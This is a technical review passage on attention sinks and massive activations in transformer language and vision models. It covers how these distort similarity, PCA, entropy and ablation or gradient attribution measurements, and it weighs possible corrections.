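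In the first layer's attention map, the separator looks like an ordinary sink. Its value is the same in every text and contains no number, but it tags the tokens that attend to it, and the second layer needs this tag to select which numbers to average. The tag carries information only because some tokens attend to the separator more than others do.

Zhang and colleagues prove that these weights solve the task as $s$ grows. The proof does not rule out other solutions, so the theorem is weaker than the abstract's claim that averaging requires the mechanism.

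Zhang and colleagues' evidence from a real language model, Phi-3 Medium, consists mainly of plots for individual heads. In layer 3, head 6, tokens attend to one of two earlier sinks. When the researchers coloured each token by the main directions of variation in the head's output, the tokens fell into groups according to the sink they attended to. Similar groups appeared in the input to the feed-forward block of layer 17. The tags may have persisted to that layer, but neighbouring tokens could also resemble one another for other reasons, and the plots don't show that layer 17 uses the grouping.

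To test whether the mechanism matters, Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by 50% with three methods. One of them, OATS, preserves the weight patterns that they believe cause sinks, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT do not. In layer 36, head 16, OATS kept a sink that the other two methods removed. The three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues infer that tags help a model keep the examples apart. But compression changes many other things in a model, so the result is only suggestive. A direct test would be to remove the tag from an otherwise intact model.

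They consider their account compatible with the no-op view. They suggest that first-token sinks may well turn heads off or act as biases, and propose that tagging explains sinks that appear later in a text.

### No-op and broadcast sinks in controlled tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks, one that requires a head to add nothing and one that requires it to pass on information. Both tasks use sequences of 32 random vectors.

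In the no-op task, a single head must add nothing to vectors that point towards a fixed direction and reproduce all the others. When the head had to add nothing, the trained models always attended to one token, the sink, whose value was near zero. The sink formed fastest when the head had to add nothing for about half of the tokens, and it also formed when the head only had to reduce its output.

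For causal tests, Fesser and colleagues used a close variant of this task that included a token carrying no information. Tokens that needed no update gave this token 99.29% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.22%. Its projected value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token whose vector extends furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that vector to every token. The position of this source token changes from one sequence to the next. In the model used for the causal tests, the source received 92.9% of the attention in the first layer and 96.7% in the second. In a model trained on the same task, the source's value vector was about as long as those of other tokens.

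The next table shows the mean squared error on each task after a change to the sink. The first three changes do not alter the attention weights.

| Change | No-op task | Broadcast task, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Insert the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Insert an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 |
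| Move the sink's attention to the other tokens | 0.144 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, the sink can lose its value without any harm, but the model needs it as a place to attend to. The high error after inserting an ordinary value confirms that the head does pass on whatever value the sink has. (The third row is uninformative for this task, since the sink token is the same in every sequence.)

In the broadcast task, inserting the source from another sequence raises the error because the model now broadcasts the wrong vector. The error against the correct answer for the inserted source falls from 1.914 to 0.230. An ordinary value from another sequence changes the output by about as much, but the error against that answer rises to 2.123. The second layer's sink therefore carries the specific content the task requires. The first layer's sink is also necessary, since setting its value to zero raises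 the error to 4.365. But inserting another source there transfers very little of that source's content, so a large effect from removing a sink does not prove that its value carries the information of interest.

### What the lengths and the rank can show

Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong sink with a near-zero output must have a small value. Suppose each token in some group gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, the head's output for each of them has a length of at most $\delta$, and no projected value is longer than $P$. The other tokens can then contribute a length of at most $\varepsilon P$, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. This gives

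$$\lVert p_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon P}{1 - \varepsilon} ,$$

where $p_s$ is the sink's projected value. If $P = 1$, $\delta = 0.02$ and the sink receives at least 0.95 of the attention, its value cannot be longer than 0.074. If the sink receives only 0.5, the limit is 1.04, which excludes nothing. At moderate sink shares, a small output can therefore also come from cancellation.

A broadcast sink has a different signature. If it receives nearly all the attention, every row of the head's output is close to a multiple of $p_s$, so the matrix of outputs has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank,

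$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2} ,$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the output matrix. The result is 1 if all rows are multiples of one vector, and it is larger if they vary in several directions.

Suppose the sink share is 0.9 in every row, and the other tokens in each row together add a vector of length 0.05. Suppose also that these added vectors are at right angles to the sink's value and spread over many directions. The stable rank is then about 1.003 if the sink's value has length 1, and about 2.2 if it has length 0.05. A low stable rank alone is weak evidence of a broadcast sink, because a head with no sink also adds nearly the same vector everywhere if it spreads its attention evenly over the same tokens in every row.

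### Both kinds in pretrained vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues then looked for these signatures in pretrained models, all of them vision transformers. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, the sinks fell into two clusters. Those in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, as expected of no-op sinks. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of about one, as expected of broadcast sinks. A version of DINOv2-G with registers (extra learned tokens that the model discards at the end) still had both clusters, but the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to CLS and image patches. Most registers acted as no-op sinks, and a smaller group acted as broadcast sinks.

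The causal tests support this classification. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but giving it an ordinary value or removing attention to it changed them much more. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect. Replacing that value with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The tested broadcast sinks therefore seem to add largely the same vector for every image. This is closer to a learned bias than to a summary of the image, and it differs from the broadcast task, where the content changes with every sequence.

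Fesser and colleagues also trained their own large vision transformers, with and without a learned gate on the head outputs. The gate should make no-op sinks unnecessary. The model without a gate averaged 0.25 no-op sinks and 0.09 broadcast sinks per image across 368 heads, while the gated model averaged 0.00 and 3.80. They conclude that gating removes no-op sinks but shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, with a penalty on sharing it through attention, reduced the gated model's broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image.

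The rise in broadcast sinks is better established than the fall in no-op sinks. These figures count a sink if at least 90% of tokens give it half or more of their attention. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every token, the model without a gate had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. The number of broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56. However, they classified sinks by the length of their value vectors, before the gate acts. A head could therefore count as broadcasting even though it is off, if it attends to a token with an ordinary value and then uses the gate to reduce its output to almost nothing. The comparison also uses only one training run per model.

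### What carries over to language models

In a language model, BOS attends only to itself, so a sink there can at most add a constant vector, scaled by the share of attention it receives. A sink at a later token, such as a period, can contain information from the tokens before it. This difference fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that first-token sinks and later sinks have different functions.

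The earlier measurements suggest that not all sinks in language models are no-op sinks. Mudarisov and colleagues found median value lengths for first-token sinks both above and below 0.2, the limit that Fesser and colleagues use, and Gemma-4's image sinks have values of ordinary size. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got worse. LLaMA2-7B worked normally when its massive activations were replaced with their averages, but not when they were set to zero. This resembles the result for broadcast sinks in vision transformers, although setting the activations to zero also disturbs the sink's key.

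These experiments show that some sinks in language models contribute, but they don't show how many heads have a no-op sink and how many have a broadcast sink. None of them replaces the sink's value in one head at a time while keeping the attention weights fixed.

### A test for a single head

The same measurements and replacements can be used on one head of a language model:

1. **Compare value lengths.** Divide the length of the sink's projected value by the average for other tokens. Fesser and colleagues treat a ratio of at most 0.2 as no-op and at least 0.5 as broadcast, and leave the range between them unclassified. In models with value biases, the ratio depends on where zero is, so it is only a first indication. It also helps to compare the length of the head's output with that of other heads in the layer, since a small ratio does not guarantee a small output.
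2. **Measure the rank of the update.** Compute the stable rank of the head's outputs at the tokens that attend strongly to the sink. If it is close to one, check that the shared direction matches the sink's value. If it does not, the shared vector comes mainly from other tokens.
3. **Replace the sink's value.** Keep the attention weights fixed and set the value to zero, then to its average over many texts, then to the value of an ordinary token. Record how much the model's loss changes each time.

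In the third step, the direct change to the head's output at token $i$ is

$$\Delta o_i = a_{is}\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_s) .$$

If the sink is the first token, the replacement should apply only to later tokens, so that the first token's vector stays intact.

| Effect of zero | Effect of the average | Likely role of the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No-op |
| Large | Small | Adds a constant vector |
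| Large | Large | Passes on content that varies between texts |

The ordinary value is a control. If even this value has no effect, the model does not depend on what this head passes on from the sink, and the other two results provide no evidence about the sink's role.

A constant vector can still carry information if only some tokens receive it, as in the averaging task. To check for this, one can replace the sink's contribution $a_{is}\,p_s$ at every later token with its average over those tokens. If the loss rises, the model uses the differences in sink share. A sink at BOS has the same $p_s$ in every text, so replacing $p_s$ with its average over texts changes nothing, and only the check across tokens can reveal more than a constant.

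The test should cover several kinds of text, because the result may hold for only one of them. The head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2-7B would probably look like a no-op if tested only on Wikipedia, but it has a function in computer code.

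## How do massive activations distort norms and similarities of hidden states?

Many analyses compare hidden states, the tokens' residual-stream vectors after a given layer, instead of attention maps. The hidden state of a token with massive activations is so much longer than the others that it can dominate any measure built from lengths or squared coordinates, such as cosine similarity or principal components. Outlier dimensions also distort these measures, but they affect nearly all tokens, so leaving out the first token does not correct for them.

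### Two kinds of large coordinate

Massive activations and outlier dimensions distort different comparisons. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon checked two LLaMA2 models and found that the two phenomena shared no coordinates.

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 with random signs. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity close to 0. If both tokens also have a value of 2,000 in the same coordinate, the cosine becomes

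$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{2000^2}{2000^2 + 4095 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000{,}163.8} \approx 0.99996 .$$

The cosine would be 1 if the other 4,095 coordinates were identical and 0.99992 if they all had opposite signs, so it hardly depends on them. The large values can also dominate Euclidean distance. If they are 2,000 and 2,100, they alone put the vectors 100 apart, while the other coordinates alone would put them only 18 apart.

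This affects comparisons between tokens that both have massive activations, such as the first tokens of two texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the first token's hidden state becomes nearly the same for all inputs, so it is a poor summary of a text. In the example, the cosine between a first token and an ordinary one is about 0.016 or −0.016, depending only on the sign of the ordinary token's value in the large coordinate. Cosines between ordinary tokens don't change.

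People often represent a text by the mean of its hidden states, and a massive activation in a single token can distort that mean. In a text of 128 tokens, a value of 2,000 in the first token adds 15.6 to the mean in its coordinate, while the values in the other coordinates mostly cancel because their signs are random. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

An outlier dimension can be much smaller than a massive activation and still distort cosine similarity, because every token has it. A value of 20 in one coordinate gives any two unrelated tokens in the example a cosine of 0.71. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) calls these coordinates "residual sinks" and reports that the learned scales in the model's normalisation are small for them. Later blocks therefore receive them at a reduced size, but a cosine computed from the raw hidden states includes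 them in full.

### Evidence from similarity scores

Researchers noticed the distortion before they separated its two causes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They called the coordinates that dominated the sum "rogue dimensions". The last column shows how much of the variation in cosine between pairs the remaining coordinates can explain:

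| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

Almost all of XLNet's average cosine similarity of 0.98 comes from a single coordinate, so the high average does not show that the model represents nearly all words alike. That coordinate also has little effect on XLNet's predictions. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth of the average.

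Rogue dimensions include both coordinates with massive activations and coordinates that are large across many tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, which is consistent with massive activations. Pairs of tokens in other positions still averaged 0.623 and 0.564, which suggests that some coordinates are large across many tokens.

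Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models' cosines were hiding useful information by comparing them with human ratings of how similar two words are. Standardising every coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one improved the agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. After this correction, cosines from later layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from middle layers. Earlier studies had found that word meaning degrades in the last layers, but at least part of that apparent degradation came from the similarity measure.

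### Principal components and dimensionality

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If a few components account for most of the variance, people conclude that the vectors occupy only a few dimensions. But a single direction can account for most of the variance because of very few tokens. If a fraction $p$ of tokens has a value $A$ in some coordinate, and the total variance of ordinary tokens is $V$, the first component's share is approximately

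$$\frac{A^2\,p(1-p)}{A^2\,p(1-p) + V} .$$

In the example, $V$ is about 164. If one token out of 128 has $A = 2{,}000$, the first component accounts for 99.5% of the variance. If only one token in 10,000 does, the component still accounts for 71%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this share with and without the first position. Leaving that position out lowered the share from 96.66% to 3.89% in GPT-2, but only from 98.24% to 91.25% in Llama-3.1-8B, which was run without a BOS token. Leaving out special tokens as well made no further difference in Llama. Its later tokens must therefore also vary strongly along one direction, perhaps because some of them have massive activations too. In Gemma-2-2B, also run without BOS, the share was below 9% whichever positions were included, so not every model has this problem in every setting.

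Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the components needed to explain a given share of variance and found that models differed sharply. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. Models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 needed hundreds at all depths. The largest activation was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Llama-3 models also have massive activations.

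Whether the input starts with a BOS token may explain much of this split. Li and Subramani collected hidden states only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama and Gemma normally receive a BOS token, which takes the first position and is never one of these words. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally receive text without one, so the sample can include words in first position. OLMo-2 fits this explanation for another reason, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, though it did find them in the earlier OLMo-7B. Li and Subramani instead attribute the low dimensionality to outlier dimensions. Repeating their analysis without first-position words would show which explanation is right.

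Their other results suggest that hidden states with few components can still hold a lot of information. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier still identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 95.9% accuracy. At the same depth, a classifier identified the base word correctly 86.5% of the time in Pythia-6.9B, which has the collapse, and 79.6% of the time in Llama-3-8B, which does not. The abstract also links strong compression to less reliable steering, which here means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the grammatical form. But the one clear failure of steering they describe is in DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has no such collapse.

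### Compression valleys

A related finding is the "compression valley", a sharp drop in the entropy of a text's hidden states in the middle layers. This entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions. If $X$ is the matrix with one hidden state per row and $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

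Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector is enough to cause the drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between the first token's vector and that of token $i$. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac1R \sum_{i \ne 1} \lVert x_i\rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i .$$

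This holds because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, and choosing $v$ along the first token's hidden state gives exactly $M + \alpha R$. For a 128-token text in the earlier example, $M$ is about 192 times $R$, so the first direction has at least 99.5% of the total. The entropy is then at most 0.08 bits, compared with 7 bits for 128 equally strong directions, even though the other 127 vectors are as varied as before.

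In six models, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS vector's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prevented massive activations from forming in LLaMA3-8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output at BOS. The normalised entropy then stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Near the end of an unmodified network, entropy rises again, mainly because the other tokens' vectors grow until the BOS vector is less than 10 times as long as they are.

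These results are strong evidence that massive activations cause the measured entropy valley, but weaker evidence that the model compresses its representation of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect the valley to the fact that classifiers trained on hidden states work best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth. But under the theorem, the entropy can collapse while every ordinary token keeps all its dimensions, so the classifiers may do well there for other reasons. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show how much of the valley comes from the rest of the text.

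### Length as a measure of importance

The length of a hidden state is an even simpler score. In the example, the first token has a length of 2,000 and an ordinary token 12.8, so a ranking by length puts the first token far ahead. But normalisation means that this length affects later blocks only indirectly, because adding the same update to a longer vector changes its direction less. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) points out that in BERT, normalisation fixes the length after every block, so length may hardly reflect importance at all.

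Researchers also use norms to measure how much each layer contributes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) divides the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the residual stream to which it is added. In Llama 3.1 70B, this relative contribution is fairly steady in the first half of the network and drops around the middle.

In such measurements, the first token can distort the average in either direction. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1.28 to each token, which is 10% of an ordinary token's length. The layer that creates the massive activation also adds 2,000 to the first token.

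| Average over 128 tokens | Layer that creates the massive activation | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first token | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the tokens' ratios | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Mean added length divided by mean residual length | 1.32 | 0.05 |

One token makes the first layer look 13 times more active than it is for the rest of the text. In the middle layers, the same token halves the apparent activity if one averages the vector lengths over tokens before dividing, but it has little effect if one divides for each token and then averages. Taking the median over tokens avoids both errors.

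*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the norm of the first token's hidden state grows from about 500 to 3,600 in the usual version of GPT-2 but stays between about 300 and 500 in a version trained to work without normalisation. Norms in that version are easier to compare across tokens.

### Comparing attention with the residual stream

The measures in the earlier sections mostly show how an attention block divides its output among tokens. They don't show how large that output is compared with what the token already had. Kobayashi and colleagues addressed this in their 2021 study. For each token $i$, they split the result of the attention block into a vector $c_i$ from all other tokens and a vector $s_i$ from the token itself, which combines its residual stream with its attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

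$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert s_i\rVert} .$$

Normalisation follows this addition in BERT, and Kobayashi and colleagues included it exactly. If $y$ is the sum of several parts $y_j$, each part becomes

$$\frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma ,$$

where $m(y_j)$ is the mean of the part's coordinates, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum's coordinates, and $\gamma$ contains the learned scales. They compared the average ratio on Wikipedia text with the values that other methods imply:

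| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights mixed equally with the residual stream | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout makes the assumption in the third row, which overstates the mixing in these models by more than a factor of two. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio is 19% to 30% at masked words, compared with 15% to 20% overall. This is expected, because BERT has to fill in masked words from context.

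These figures do not carry over directly to models with massive activations, because BERT resets the length of every vector after each block, while Llama models keep the large values in the residual stream. The first token's ratio is zero with or without massive activations, since it can attend only to itself. Massive activations lower the ratio at later tokens that have them, such as the first period in LLaMA2-7B. If other tokens contribute a vector of length 5, the ratio is 28% for an ordinary token with a vector of length 12.8 and 0.25% for a period with an activation of 2,000.

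Measuring after normalisation does not by itself change the ratio, because the formula divides both parts by the same $s(y)$. Only the learned scales and the subtraction of the mean, which RMSNorm omits, can change it. If the scale is 0.01 for the massive coordinate and 1 for the others, the period's ratio rises from 0.25% to 17%. A ratio computed without the learned scales can therefore be far from the ratio in the next block's input.

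The 0.25% ratio correctly reflects that attention barely changes the direction of the period's vector at that point, but the update isn't necessarily lost. A block near the end of the network subtracts the massive values, and the small updates that have accumulated since then make up much more of what remains. Multiplying such ratios across all layers would not account for this change.

### How sparse autoencoders handle the first token

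A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat these features as candidates for the concepts a model represents. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction, so the same percentage error adds more to the loss when the vector is longer. In the example, a 1% error in a first token of length 2,000 adds 400 to the loss, while reconstructing an ordinary token as all zeros adds only 164.

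Developers deal with this in different ways:

- *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, excludes BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training. It then divides all hidden states by one fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. The division leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged, so only the exclusion protects against a very long BOS vector.
- *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) instead rescales every hidden state in GPT-2 Small to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or 27.7. A long token then counts no more than any other, but the SAE receives no information about the original lengths.
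- *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises the input to zero mean and unit variance, using statistics from 50,000 samples.

Removing a dominant direction from the hidden states can change a study's conclusions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two SAEs trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared only 4% of their top 50 features. When the first principal component was removed from the hidden states, they shared 86%. Removing between 2 and 50 components gave 74% to 90%, with no clear trend. Most of the disagreement therefore depended on one direction, although the 4% figure alone might suggest that SAE features are arbitrary. However, the comparison covers only one layer, two seeds and a million training tokens.

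An SAE can't be expected to reconstruct tokens well if they were excluded from its training. If BOS was excluded, an experiment that replaces hidden states with SAE reconstructions should leave BOS unchanged. Excluding only special tokens doesn't remove an ordinary word in first position, which can have massive activations when the text has no BOS.

### What each correction costs

No single correction repairs every measure. The table applies several of them to many unrelated 128-token texts like those in the example, where only the first token has a value of 2,000:

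| Correction | Cosine between two first tokens | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99996 | 99.5% |
| Subtract the mean vector | 0.99996 | 99.5% |
| Rescale every vector to the same length | 0.99996 | 0.8% |
| Standardise every coordinate | 0.03 | under 0.1% |
| Remove the large coordinate | about 0 | under 0.1% |
| Leave out the first token | – | under 0.1% |

Rescaling corrects PCA but not cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. Measuring after normalisation therefore only partly helps. Such measurements show what the next block receives, provided the normalisation includes the learned scales. But normalisation shrinks a first token's ordinary coordinates to almost nothing, so it is a poor way to recover what they contain.

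Excluding the first token leaves the others unchanged and is usually the safest start. However, it allows no conclusions about that token and misses massive activations elsewhere, as the Llama figures suggest. Excluding any token whose largest coordinate exceeds a threshold in magnitude also catches these, but the threshold must suit the model. Neither method removes outlier dimensions.

Standardising handles both kinds of large coordinate, but it gives every coordinate equal weight, including those the model barely uses. It also depends on the sample. If one token in 128 has a value of 2,000, the standard deviation of that coordinate is about 176, and the ordinary values of 0.2 shrink to about 0.001, which nearly erases any information ordinary tokens hold there. If the sample contains no first tokens, the standard deviation is only 0.2, so a first token's value becomes about 10,000 after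 standardising and dominates as before.

Removing coordinates or principal components requires choosing how many to remove, and may delete information along with the distortion. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the mean and the top seven components, following an earlier rule of thumb. This helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better, while in GPT-2 no number they tried gave a significant improvement. They also compared the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values, which needs no reference sample. Using ranks improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, but often less than standardising did, because ranks discard the size of all differences, including meaningful ones.

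## Do ablation and gradient methods avoid the problem?

Ablation and gradient methods measure how a model's output responds to a change, so a large attention weight alone does not count as a large effect. But each method compares the model with an alternative state, called the baseline. An experiment on the massive activations of LLaMA2 models shows that the same sink can look indispensable or irrelevant depending on the baseline.

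### Zero and mean ablation

As described earlier, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that LLaMA2-7B tolerates average values in place of its massive activations, but not zeros. LLaMA2-13B behaved the same way:

| Change | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
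| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is an average over five tests. Three have two possible answers per question and two usually have four, so guessing would score about 40%. Neither model did better than that when the massive activations were set to zero.

A component can therefore be indispensable yet carry almost no information about the input. If its value for text $x$ is $c(x) = m + \delta(x)$, where $m$ is the average over texts, then zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B hardly vary between texts, so nearly all their value is $m$.

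The later layers also never otherwise receive a zero in that place. Zero lies 18 standard deviations from the average in the 7B model and 88 in the 13B model. As a control, Sun and colleagues set the same number of median-sized activations to zero, which did no harm. But those activations average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is an ordinary value for them. The control shows that the damage depends on which activations one sets to zero, but not that the massive ones hold more information.

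### The same test on other models

Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models with massive activations, this time with a BOS token in the input. A selection of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
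| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The mean ablation confirms the 2024 result, but the zero ablation does so only for some models. Under zero ablation, six of the 17 models collapsed, three got much worse, and in the other eight perplexity rose by at most 11%. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tended to be worse in models where massive activations appear and disappear abruptly, though Gemma-7B is an exception.

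A small effect from removing massive activations does not prove that a model can do without them. The experimenters removed them only where they first appeared, but in Falcon-2-11B these activations grow in several steps across later layers, which may have rebuilt them. Removing them again after every layer would show whether the model needs them.

The size of the collapse is hard to interpret too. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma-7B. A perplexity of 10²⁴ means the model has become confidently wrong, which losing information alone would not explain.

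### The first token under each kind of ablation

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another text. Activation patching does the same with a matched pair of prompts, such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and the same sentence with "Oakland". The experimenter runs the model on both, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

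None of this can have any effect at a BOS token. As Lee points out, attention never updates the first token with anything from other tokens, so each layer computes its vector from its own previous vector alone:

$$h_1^{(\ell+1)} = G_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}\big) .$$

If two texts start with the same token, $h_1$ is therefore identical in both at every layer. Its average over such texts is also the same vector, so mean ablation, resample ablation and patching all replace it with a copy of itself. They measure an effect of exactly zero, even in a model that collapses without its massive activations. The same is true of every token before "Dallas" in the example.

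This depends on the standard architecture. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a modification that makes the first token's vector depend on the prompt. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images, the vector then varied more between inputs than an ordinary prompt token's vector, and the first token attracted less attention. Patching the first token's vector could then change the answer.

Even in a standard model, changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" can change how much later tokens attend to BOS. The BOS vector stays the same, so patching can detect this change only if it targets the later tokens' attention weights or the heads' outputs.

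Mean ablation also depends on which tokens go into the average. In the earlier 128-token example, where only the first token has a value of 2,000, the average over all positions is about 16. Inserting this average at the first token removes more than 99% of the massive activation, which is almost a zero ablation. Inserting it at an ordinary token, whose coordinates are all about 0.2, makes the token's vector about 60% longer, and normalisation then shrinks its other coordinates by more than a third.

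According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), automatic methods for finding the components behind a behaviour often ignore token positions, which can lead to this mistake. Averaging separately at each position is enough for the first token, but not for a sink at the first period, whose position varies between texts. Owen and colleagues instead located the massive activations and used one average for those at the first token and another for those elsewhere.

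Deleting a token from the text moves all later tokens up by one position. If the text has no BOS token, deleting the first word puts the second word in first position, where it usually develops massive activations and loses most of its own content in normalisation, so the test measures damage to both words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the shift by keeping the position and letting any token in the vocabulary fill it. This works for ordinary words, but not for a BOS token that opened every training text, because no other token could realistically take its place.

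### Gradient times input

Ablating every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. If $S$ is the log-probability of an answer and $z$ is a vector inside the model, gradient times input gives $z$ the score

$$z \cdot \nabla_z S \approx S(z) - S(0) .$$

*ABLE* (2026) computes this for the embeddings of all tokens in a question with one forward and one backward pass. The right-hand side shows that the score is a linear estimate of zero ablation, so its baseline is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes it as a special case of DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with a reference state the user chooses. Attribution patching replaces $z$ with the difference between its values in two prompts, which makes the score of a shared first token exactly zero.

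For a sink, the result depends on where in the head one takes the gradient. With $g$ for the gradient of $S$ at the head's output $o_i$ and $p_j$ for the projected value vector of token $j$, the score of $j$ through its value is

$$a_{ij}\; g\cdot p_j .$$

This resembles a contribution weight but measures alignment with the answer instead of with the head's output. A no-op sink scores near zero, but a broadcast sink can score high even if it adds the same vector in every text.

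The sink also affects the output by taking attention away from other tokens. The gradient with respect to the score $s_{ij}$ that enters the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\; g\cdot(p_j - o_i) .$$

Suppose the sink has a value of zero and 99% of the attention, and let $R = g\cdot o_i$ be the head's whole contribution to the answer. If $S$ responds linearly to the head's output, then:

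| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient times value, sink | 0 |
| Gradient times value, all other tokens together | $R$ |
| Gradient with respect to the sink's score | $-0.99\,R$ |
| Actual effect of removing the sink from the softmax | $+99\,R$ |

Removing the sink multiplies the weights of all other tokens by 100, and neither gradient shows this. The softmax is saturated, so a small change in the sink's score moves little attention, while a large change moves almost all of it. Multiplying the gradient by the score doesn't help. For example, if the sink's score is 5, adding 10 to every score in the row changes the sink's result from $-4.95\,R$ to $-14.85\,R$, even though all attention weights stay the same.

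### Large norms and integrated gradients

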